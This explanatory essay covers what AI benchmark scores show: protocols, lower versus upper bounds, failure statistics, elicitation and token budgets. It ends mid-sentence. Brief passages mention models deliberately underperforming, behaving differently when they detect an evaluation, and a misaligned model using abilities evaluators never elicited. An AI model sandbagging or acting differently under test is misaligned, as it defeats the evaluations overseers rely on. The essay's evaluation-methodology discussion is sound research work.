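# Benchmark scores as partial evidence of what AI models can do

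## What a benchmark score is and what people infer from it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems, pictures to describe or office work. Researchers run an AI model on all of them and report the result as one number, usually the percentage of tasks it completed successfully. Most of these models are large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text. This ability lets them answer questions, write code and operate other software.

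*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a horizontal groove in a surface held a level "bench" for a measuring rod and gave surveyors a fixed point for comparing heights. AI benchmarks also provide a fixed point for comparison, but people infer more from them. A surveyor wants to know the height being measured, whereas someone who learns that a model correctly answered 60 per cent of a set of cybersecurity questions seldom cares about those particular questions. They want to know whether the model could break into a hospital's network or help to protect one, and answering that from the score requires several further assumptions.

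### What goes into a score

A benchmark consists mainly of a dataset and a metric. Each item in the dataset typically pairs an input, such as a question, with the output the designers count as correct. The metric turns the model's outputs into a measure of success.

A language model takes in text and produces text, so evaluators need software to connect it to the dataset. This software, called the harness, adds instructions to each question ("Answer with a single letter"), sends it to the model, limits how much the model may write and picks the answer out of the reply. The harness is part of the protocol, which covers everything about how evaluators run the test, including the computing budget, the number of attempts, any feedback along the way and the marking. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for independent evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation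 and Science, advises them to record the model version, the company that hosted the model, the prompts and the settings with every result. Without these details, others may be unable to interpret or repeat the result.

Marking is easy when the model chooses among listed options. When it writes an essay or a plan, a human or a second language model judges the answer, often against a rubric that describes what each grade requires. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so careful evaluators ask each question several times. They can then average the scores from all attempts, mark only the majority answer, or give credit if any attempt succeeded. A reported score of 60 per cent may come from any of these methods, which can produce very different scores for the same model.

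Tests of agents have more components. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), describes an agent system as one or more generative models together with software that gives them tools for acting. On a list of questions, a model might have to identify which of four lines of code lets an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. In an agent test, it might have to retrieve a hidden file from a practice server. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that keeps any damage from spreading, and returns the output. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and so on until it submits the file's contents or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt. A short program then checks whether the contents are right.

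An early mistake in an agent test can ruin every later step, though the model may notice it and recover, whereas a mistake on a list of questions affects only one answer. Under all-or-nothing marking, a run that stops one command short of completing the task scores zero, the same as a run that never got started. A missing tool or a badly configured sandbox can also make a task impossible for any model. In both kinds of test, the score describes how a model performed under one protocol.

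### Capability, competence and performance

People usually want to conclude from a score that a model can or cannot do something, such as find software flaws. But "can" is hard to define. A single success is not enough, because a program that output random words would eventually produce any given answer. A capability requires reliable success over a range of tasks. Requiring reliable success in one particular test is too strict, because the same model may fail under one wording of the instructions and succeed under another. It is too lenient, however, to require reliable success only under at least one set of conditions, since a model with no knowledge of the subject could get full marks if the prompt contained the answer key.

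Since the early twentieth century, philosophers have analysed human ability by saying that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. The same approach repairs the definition of capability for models. A model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant tasks whenever it "tries" to do them. It counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting the task.

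Trying, in this sense, implies no will or intention, and evaluators can look for it in a model's behavior. Suppose a model reads forty lines of code and names line 12 as the flaw. If an evaluator repairs line 12 and plants a flaw in line 30, the answer should change. If the evaluator only renames the variables, the answer should stay the same. A model that passes both checks is responding to the flaw. If the model still names line 12 after the repair, it is doing something else, perhaps repeating an answer from its training data, and its original correct answer is no evidence that it can find flaws. A model can also try and fail, if its answers shift with the relevant features of the code but are wrong.

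Cognitive scientists draw a related distinction between competence and performance. Competence is the underlying capability, which stays the same from one occasion to the next. Performance is what happens on a given occasion, and it also depends on many other factors. A student who fails a French exam because she has a high fever still knows French. An unclear prompt, a small budget or a missing tool can hurt a model's performance in the same way. A benchmark score records performance, and people infer competence from it.

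The distinction affects how to compare two models. A prompt may suit one model and hamper the other, so giving both the same prompt may not be fair. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants identical marking in every case, but it allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to learn what each model is capable of. The distinction also separates a model from the product around it. If a company's filter stops every piece of malicious code from reaching the public, the model can still produce such code even though the product cannot supply it to anyone.

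The conditional definition has its own difficulties. If a model refuses nearly every question on a topic, evaluators have few attempts to judge and should be cautious about drawing conclusions about the capability. Training can also produce a model that no prompt can get to attempt some harmful task. It may be true that this model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it can no longer do the task. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in people who cannot bring themselves to try. One solution is to require that some further action, practically open to the person, would in fact lead to success. The simpler definition is adequate for most tests.

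### From sixty correct answers to behaviour in use

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 cybersecurity questions correctly. People draw four claims from a result like this, each stronger than the last.

1. The record: on this run, under this protocol, the model answered 60 of these 100 questions correctly.
2. The success rate: under the same protocol, it would answer about 60 per cent of similar questions correctly.
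3. The capability: the model has a fair but incomplete command of cybersecurity.
4. The behaviour in use: working for a security team, or for a criminal, the model will find some of the flaws in real software and miss others.

Even as a record, a score is accurate only if the answer key is right and the software worked. If the harness accepted only the letter C and the model wrote "the third option", the harness marked a correct answer wrong. The company that hosts a model may also run it in a compressed or badly configured form, which is hard for evaluators to notice if they look only at the average score.

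NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the institute's statistical guidance for evaluators, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. Each is the model's average chance of answering a question correctly on one attempt, taken over the set or the population. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample of the population, the score estimates generalized accuracy with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049, and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 50 to 70 per cent. This interval is generally too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency from one attempt to the next.

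Two models can have the same benchmark score but differ in how consistently they answer each question. For example, one model might get the same 60 questions right every time and always fail the other 40, while another has a 60 per cent chance on every question. Both would score about 60, but the first would be reliable on part of the material and the second on none of it. Running the same test again on the first model would add nothing. Real results show a milder contrast. NIST compared two tasks from a reasoning benchmark on which a group of models averaged about 83 per cent. The models answered each question more consistently on word problems about simple tables than when judging whether arguments were valid, but their success varied more between questions on the word problems.

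This arithmetic assumes that the questions are a random sample, which is convenient but usually false. No list exists of all cybersecurity questions from which to draw a hundred. People wrote or collected the questions in the benchmark, so "similar questions" means questions that might have been written or collected in the same way.

A claim about capability goes beyond the success rate in two ways. First, it generalizes from one kind of question to a skill. This assumes construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Questions about encryption standards, for instance, might measure vocabulary more than the ability to attack or defend a computer. Second, it generalizes from the model's performance under one protocol to the model itself. This assumes that the protocol brought out the model's ability and that the correct answers came from doing the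 task. Guessing alone can raise a score considerably. If every question has four options, a model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest will score about 60% on average.

The claim about behaviour in use assumes that test conditions resemble conditions of use, a property evaluators call external validity. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) note that the same score of 60 per cent predicts similar performance on other questions from the same standardized set, but that real tasks do not come from standardized sets. Real software runs to millions of lines and does not come with four answers to choose from. Users may be more or less skilled than the evaluator, and may have better tools and more time. Results in use could therefore be worse or much better than the score suggests. They also depend on propensity,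 meaning what the model tends to do when it has a choice, which a capability test does not measure.

Some users can predict how well a model will work for them without deciding which capability a test measures. A firm that wants a model to sort its security alerts can draw 100 of last month's alerts at random, have its staff label them and test the model on those. If next month's alerts resemble last month's, and the firm uses the model the same way it tested it, the firm can use the success rate to forecast how well the model will do the job. The makers of general benchmarks cannot do this, because they do not know what their readers will use the model for.

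### Who relies on scores

Developers need to infer less from a score than other users do. They run benchmarks throughout a model's development as a cheap way to track progress, for which it is often enough to know whether this week's version beats last week's on the same questions. They also feature scores prominently in their announcements, where the public takes them as claims about capability. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

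Buyers want to know how a model will behave in use. The General Services Administration, the US government's procurement agency, announced a partnership with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help it "select and interpret benchmarks" and to test models in real federal workflows. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* includes procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. It says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but recommends them particularly to organizations that are short of time, expertise or resources.

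For regulators, a score can have legal consequences. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the European Union's current rule. A general-purpose model is put in the "systemic risk" class, which carries extra duties, if it has high-impact capabilities according to suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, so benchmarks are one of several routes into the class. A regulator who uses benchmarks to keep a model out of the class needs evidence that the model lacks a capability.

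Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can show that a model has at least a certain level of capability but cannot establish an upper bound, because a model that failed under one protocol might succeed under a better one. Another objection to treating a score as an upper bound is that a benchmark keeps its tasks, tools and rules fixed. Outside the test, a model may pick up what it lacks from the material in front of it, users learn how to get more out of it, and institutions reorganize their work around it. If both objections are sound, a score of 60 out of 100 is some evidence of the least the model can do, but very little evidence of the most that anyone could do with it.

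## Why a success shows more than a failure

Two symbols help to state the argument about lower and upper bounds exactly. Let S(m, e) be the rate at which model m succeeds on a set of tasks under protocol e. Now think of an actor who wants to use the model, such as a hospital or a criminal group, and consider every protocol that this actor could afford: every prompt its staff might write, every tool they might connect, and as many attempts and as much computing as their budget allows. C(m) is the model's success rate under the best of these protocols:

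C(m) = max S(m, e), over every protocol e that the actor could afford.

No protocol in this collection beats the best one, so

S(m, e) ≤ C(m).

If a model succeeds on 60 per cent of the tasks under one affordable protocol, C(m) is at least 60 per cent. It may be 61 per cent or 100 per cent. The score doesn't show how much higher C(m) is, if at all, because that depends on protocols the evaluator did not run.

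A model can do a task if at least one affordable protocol gets it to succeed, so a single success settles the question. Showing that it cannot do the task requires showing that every affordable protocol fails. In software testing, failure is the conclusive result, because one input on which a program fails proves that it has a bug. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in *Structured programming* that testing can never show that a program has no bugs, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Similarly, one wrong sum refutes the claim that a model always adds correctly, but no number of correct sums proves it.

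For the lower bound to hold, the successes have to be genuine, so answers that the model copied do not count. The scoring also has to be correct. If a faulty checker accepted ten wrong answers on a 100-question test, a score of 60 supports a bound of only 50. Finally, the protocol has to be one that the actor could carry out. A company that tests a version of its model without safety training, using more computing power than any customer could buy, learns what the company could do with the model, but an outsider's C(m) may be lower.

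The lower bound holds only for the tasks in the test, which may be very different from the tasks people worry about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators cannot watch an amateur try to build one with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. A high score then sets a lower bound on how useful the model is in that exam, but it takes a separate argument to show that the model would help someone build a weapon.

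### Why failures leave the upper bound open

Barnett and Thiergart argue that completing a task conclusively establishes a capability, while failing it does not rule the capability out. The first claim is right as long as the premises above hold. They conclude that security measures must cover at least what a model has demonstrated, and must go further by an unknown margin.

Evaluators can't easily rule out that a better protocol might succeed where another failed, because they have no principled way to tell when elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do, is complete. In one case, a new harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on a set of software flaws from 5 to 71 per cent. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts and the last thirty bring no improvement, that is a reason to stop trying prompts of that kind, but a different tool or a month of further training might still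 improve the result.

They also point to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a skill from material in its input. If a dangerous task requires five skills and a model has three and part of a fourth, evaluators cannot easily predict whether it would learn the rest from a manual or from its own earlier attempts. Even a model that narrowly fails at all five might learn enough to complete the task. A model might also underperform on purpose. Evaluators can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of success, but they have no such examples for tasks that no human has accomplished.

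Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is weaker for misuse by people than for models acting on their own, because misuse is limited to what human attackers could get out of the model. If evaluators could elicit more than any attacker could, their best result would be an upper limit on the attackers' C(m). Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, particularly if evaluators can retrain the model and attackers cannot steal it. They think that current evaluations fall well short of this, and that outsiders can hardly judge what a hostile state could do, because that information is secret. A misaligned model acting on its own, however, might use abilities that no human evaluator had elicited.

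Some evaluators nevertheless need an upper bound, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces such a bound for a particular deployment. Others work with the lower bound and ask how misleading it is likely to be. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) mathematically models testers who use the highest level of danger they have found as their estimate. It examines how biased that estimate will be and how much AI will have improved by the time testers notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

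The difference between what a success shows and what a failure shows is larger for claims about "AI" in general, because these claims cover different models as well as different protocols. One model doing a task is enough to show that AI can do it, but if one model fails, another may still succeed. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluated language models. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts stated their conclusions about AI in general, not just the models tested. The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. On a general index of capability, the median gap was about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

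Many of these papers also did not report the protocol. Only 21.2 per cent of the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, reported whether the evaluators had switched reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat the tests, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures a newer model or a better protocol would overturn. A reader who sees "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" in an abstract usually cannot tell whether the claim is based on a small, old model with no tools and only one attempt per case.

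### What a run of failures does establish

Repeated failures do limit how high a model's success rate is likely to be. If a model fails a task in all 50 attempts, however, the standard-error formula from the example of 60 correct answers out of 100 can't show that limit. It gives √(0 × 1 / 50), or zero, as if 50 failures proved that the model would never succeed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies it only for large samples. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate in only 92.5 per cent of their simulated tests.

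An exact limit takes one line of algebra. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Any higher success rate would have made an unbroken run of failures even less likely. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>,

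which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that fails a task 50 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were 1 per cent, it would fail all 50 attempts about 60 per cent of the time. Someone who made 300 attempts with the same model would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

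The attempts also have to be independent, and often they are not. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. Evaluators often write their prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide roughly as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. Kaur counts a hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, as a single attempt.

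The limit applies only to S(m, e), the success rate under the protocol tested, however many attempts the evaluator makes. It gives no information about C(m), because every attempt used the same e. Suppose the harness gives the model no way to run code. Three thousand failures then show that the model almost never succeeds without running code. Another three thousand would tighten the limit further but would provide no information about what happens when the model can run code.

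### How many attempts a negative claim needs

Evaluators who want to report that a capability is absent at a given success rate can calculate in advance how many attempts they need. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator chooses a threshold, such as a success rate of 1 per cent, and tests whether the results are strong enough to reject a true rate at or above it.

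A model with a success rate of exactly 1 per cent will fail all 100 attempts in a test 37 per cent of the time, so 100 straight failures cannot rule out that rate at the usual 5 per cent level. The smallest test that can rule it out has 299 attempts, all of which must fail. A model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, well below the 1 per cent threshold, will still succeed at least once in about a quarter of such tests. A test with 473 attempts can rule out a 1 per cent rate even if the model succeeds once, and it would correctly do so for the 0.1 per cent model about 92 per cent of the time.

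Evaluators need more failures in a row when they test for several capabilities at once, because each test is another chance to clear a model wrongly. The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and the same 1 per cent threshold, each test needs 528 failures in a row. Evaluators can save some of this effort with sequential testing, which means checking results as they come in and stopping once they are decisive. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that this can reduce the average number of attempts by up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent.

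They then applied these methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a dangerous capability were underpowered, because they had too few attempts to support the thresholds implied by their own policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the tests could not have justified that conclusion.

Medical researchers have long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, a statistics note for doctors, describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. With 100 patients, the trial had a 5 per cent chance of finding a significant difference if the treatments differed by as much as the researchers thought worth detecting. It found none, and they concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

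### The lower bound is uncertain too

A finite test gives only an estimate of S(m, e), so even the lower bound has a margin of error. In the earlier example, a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions were a random sample, the lowest true rate that would produce 60 or more correct answers at least 5 per cent of the time is about 51 per cent. The result therefore supports the claim "at least 51 per cent on questions like these, under this protocol" with 95 per cent confidence. The claim "at least 60 per cent" has much weaker support, because a model with a true rate slightly below 60 per cent would get 60 or more correct almost half the time.

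Searching for the best protocol biases scores upward, the opposite of under-elicitation. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 questions each. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 59 per cent on average, through luck alone. An evaluator who reports only that score overstates C(m), which is 50 per cent. The evaluator can easily avoid this bias by choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and then measuring the model's score with it on another.

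More questions bring the estimated floor closer to S(m, e), and an evaluator can calculate how many are enough. No such calculation exists for the gap between S(m, e) and C(m).

### How much a failure should lower the odds

Failures are still some evidence about C(m). A locksmith who fails to open a safe after a week of trying has learned more about the safe than a passer-by who tugs once at the handle, because the locksmith was more likely to succeed if the safe could be opened at all.

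Let a be the probability that a model passes a test if it has the capability, and b the probability that it passes if it lacks the capability. By Bayes' rule, passing multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by a/b, and failing multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b).

Suppose a fairly weak test has a = 0.3 and b = 0.01, and an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the capability. A success multiplies the odds by 30 and raises the probability to about 97 per cent. A failure multiplies them by about 0.7 and lowers the probability only to 41 per cent. Successes are strong evidence even in a weak test because models without the capability so rarely succeed. Failures become strong evidence only when a is close to 1. If a were 0.95, a failure would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

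Kaur uses a formula of this kind to measure what red-team tests can show, but notes that a is difficult to estimate. Evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability, on which they can check how often the test brings it out. Kaur writes that laboratories often have such models, but almost none report the results of this check. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test behaves differently when it detects an evaluation and the control does not. The estimate of a will then be too high, and the failure will look more reassuring than it is. There may be no control for a capability that no existing model has.

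Kaur also objects to the view that a clean safety record is always weaker evidence than a single harmful output. On questions about rates, that view is sometimes wrong. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model produces harmful outputs on 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent of prompts. No harmful outputs in 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, while one harmful output favours it by only about 7 to 1. Both results favour the lower rate because the evaluator should expect between two and six harmful outputs at these rates, so even one is fewer than expected. For rarer harms, the usual view is right. If the two candidate rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a clean record favours the lower by only 1.3 to 1, while a single harmful output favours the higher by about 1.5 to 1.

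These figures all measure how often a model does something under one procedure. When Kaur asks instead whether any procedure could produce the output, the full asymmetry between success and failure applies again. If the output is rare, a record with no successes, however long, barely changes the odds that some procedure could produce it. But a reproduced success raises those odds greatly, by a factor of about 100 if the procedure gives false positives 1 per cent of the time.

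### From a finite test to a whole family of tasks

An arithmetic test contains only some sums, but a claim about a model's arithmetic covers every sum. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a finite number of tests can support a claim about a family of tasks. They treat the model as a black box with fixed behaviour, so their results concern S(m, e) and do not address elicitation. Their answer depends on whether the claim is about averages or about every case.

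Finite tests work for estimating averages. Suppose a hospital group wants to know a model's error rate in each of k departments, to within a margin ε. If the departments' questions have nothing in common, it has to test each department separately, and the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to k/ε². If the questions overlap, the evaluator can draw from one pool for all the departments and weight the results for each. A question that is twice as common in cardiology as in the pool counts double in the estimate for cardiology.

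How well this works depends on how closely a single pool can match every department. Wu and colleagues measure the mismatch between a department's distribution of questions p and the pool's distribution q by

χ²(p‖q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)²,

where the sum runs over all questions z. The evaluator chooses the pool that makes the worst department's mismatch as small as possible, and the value that remains is V, the χ²-radius of the family. They prove that the number of tests needed to estimate every error rate within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

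(1 + V) · log(k/δ) / ε².

V is 0 if all the departments have the same questions, and at most 1 if each draws evenly on half of a common bank of questions. In the second case, with δ at 5 per cent, going from 10 departments to 1,000 less than doubles the bound, whereas testing each department separately would multiply the work by at least a hundred. They also prove that, for a broad class of test designs, the number of tests has to grow with V.

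These guarantees require no assumptions about how the model works, but the evaluator must know every department's distribution of questions and be able to sample from the pool. A hospital group with good records could come close to meeting both conditions.

Claims about every case are harder to establish. Suppose each task is a string of 40 binary digits, which makes about 1.1 trillion tasks. One model answers all of them correctly. A second fails on a block of 270,000 consecutive tasks at an unknown place and answers the rest correctly. A million tests have only about a one-in-four chance of hitting the block. If they miss it, the two models produce identical results, so any estimate of the number of failures will be badly wrong for one of them. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because every answer is correct until a test hits the block.

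The general theorem covers tasks of n binary digits. With T tests, an evaluator cannot reliably count failures to within M for all models if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible tasks. The theorem holds even for very small programs, because a program needs only two comparisons to check whether a task falls within a block. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

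How much this matters depends on how the model is used. The second model fails on about one task in four million, which makes no practical difference to its average success rate. Users can ignore the problem when the model checks invoices, but not when they rely on it to block attacks, because attackers look for the inputs on which it fails.

A finite set of tests can certify every case if results on the tested tasks constrain results on the untested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which checks whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, 20 random tests have a more than 99.9999 per cent chance of exposing a wrong one. It is not yet known which properties of real models could constrain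 untested results in a similar way.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a one-sided bound with a different source, the evaluator's own limits. The theorem concerns which inputs an agent can tell apart. If a model treats two X-rays as identical, it must give both the same diagnosis. If the correct diagnoses differ, it gets at least one wrong, and an evaluator who can tell the X-rays apart will notice. A model that can make all the evaluator's distinctions and more can answer exactly as if it made only the evaluator's, and no behavioural test would reveal the difference. Passing such a test therefore shows that the model discriminates at least as finely as the evaluator, but sets no upper limit on how finely it discriminates.

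Eliciting the model better does not raise this floor, though a more discerning evaluator can. The theorem is about what a model could do in principle. It assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input and that the evaluator tries every relevant input. It also applies only to telling inputs apart, which a task may require but which is never enough to do the task. For example, a program that copies its input back to the user distinguishes every input from every other, but may be unable to do anything else.

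## How budget, tools and retries change the score

Evaluators can raise a model's score without changing the model. They can let it use tools and more tokens, keep its reasoning from one step to the next, summarise its history when it gets too long, or answer again. They can also tell it whether an answer was right. These changes add almost nothing on some benchmarks and ten points or more on others. A harness that combined several of them raised one model's score by more than eighty points.

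The jump from 5 to 71 per cent that Barnett and Thiergart cite came from Project Naptime in 2024, in which Google security researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo tools that a human would use to look for software flaws, including a debugger and a way to run Python code. In December of that year, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 per cent, according to the benchmark's creator, François Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). The tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score far more than the extra computing raised o3's, although o3 also had much less room to improve.

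### Measuring success at every budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied token budgets in the most detail. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They added AISI's earlier results on two hacking benchmarks, which brought in six more models. The twelve models came out between April 2025 and April 2026.

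In the main experiment, every model used the same simple harness, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When a model's history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, but the run ended if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent. Each model attempted each task ten times. The harness only acknowledged each answer in five of these runs, and reported whether it was correct in the other five.

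McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens a model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. They then plotted a cumulative success curve, which shows the percentage of runs that had succeeded by each token count. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimated score for every smaller token budget, provided the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit.

To check whether the curve was still rising at the largest budget, they compared its height there with its height at half that budget:

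g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log<sub>10</sub> 2.

The result is a slope in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. Suppose a model makes 20 runs with a cap of 10 million tokens. Eight succeed within the first million, three more by 5 million and one more by 10 million, so the score is 40, 55 and 60 per cent at those budgets. The slope at the cap is (60 − 55) / log₁₀(10/5), or about 17 points per tenfold increase. If that slope continued, the score would reach about 77 per cent at 100 million tokens, but it might equally level off at 61.

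McFadyen and colleagues treat a slope below 1 as a plateau. On a small benchmark, a single run can decide whether a model's curve counts as one. Their FrontierMath set of advanced mathematics problems had only 12 tasks, so each model made 60 runs with feedback and 60 without. With 60 runs, one success in the second half of the budget raises the curve by 1.7 points and its slope by 5.5. On the benchmarks with 100 tasks, one late success raises the slope by only 0.7, and the curve still counts as a plateau.

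The curve can never fall, because a run counts as successful even if the model later replaces its correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues marked only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against doctors' rubrics, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The curve therefore shows what a user could get from the model if they could recognise its best answer.

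### How much a larger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at their own, larger caps. The gains below are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
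| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied greatly between models, by a reported 10 to 11 points either way. Evaluators already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, which leaves less to gain. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work on budgets, reports that performance on these two software benchmarks rose by about 25 per cent when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The figures are compatible because they start from different budgets. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would miss gains that the usual budgets already capture.

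Token budgets also affected scores on AISI's hacking tasks. Its suite has 71 short exercises, and in each one the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. All ten models tested were still improving at the cap of 50 million.

### When the curve goes flat

A flat curve of score against token budget might mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability, or that the harness prevents it from making good use of more tokens. On HealthBench, all six models' scores leveled off within the typical 16,000 tokens, and a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing.

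Most runs used far less than that budget. Without feedback, between 92 and 100 per cent of runs on HealthBench, FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and a higher cap cannot help such runs. The harness prompted the model to try a substantially different approach after each answer, so the repetition is some evidence that the model had run out of new approaches. A different prompt or a separate program for choosing what to try next might still have led it to new answers. On TerminalBench, however, about a third of runs without feedback exhausted their tokens, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

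McFadyen and colleagues also calculated the effect of dividing the same total budget among ten shorter, independent attempts. On HealthBench, they counted an attempt as successful if it matched or beat the median score. The success rate rose from 50 per cent for one long attempt to 78 per cent for the best of ten short ones. The plateau therefore resulted partly from using every token on one continuous attempt. However, achieving this gain requires someone to pick the best of the ten attempts, and a patient asking for advice doesn't have a doctor's rubric for doing so.

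Dividing the budget also raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, from 42 to 61 per cent, but it added only about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. Tasks in the latter two benchmarks take many steps, and an attempt with a tenth of the tokens may end before the model makes useful progress. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

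### Second answers and feedback

Letting a model answer again within the same run raised success rates on all five benchmarks in the main experiment. From the first submission to the best level reached, the gain was 6 percentage points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 each on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Two or three extra answers brought most of the gain on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but models needed 12 or 13 submissions to get 90 per cent of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam.

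Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Extra submissions there added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 points when it was not. The runs were mostly many short answers, so some of this gain probably came from the model guessing until it was told an answer was right. The evaluators had removed the multiple-choice questions, which are far easier to guess. On TerminalBench, feedback did not significantly change how often models eventually succeeded, but with feedback they reached 90 per cent of their gain in 5 submissions instead of 14.

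Whether a test should include such feedback depends on the use the evaluator has in mind. A programmer can run code against tests, and a mathematician can run a formal proof through a proof checker, so a model working for either would get reliable feedback. A lawyer asking an open-ended question would have no answer to compare the model's with. A model's score with feedback is a lower bound on what it can do for the programmer, but not for the lawyer.

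### Why long tasks and new models lose most

AISI compared the time that skilled people need for a task with the smallest number of tokens that any agent had used to complete it. The comparison covered 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. In both groups the relationship was roughly a power law,

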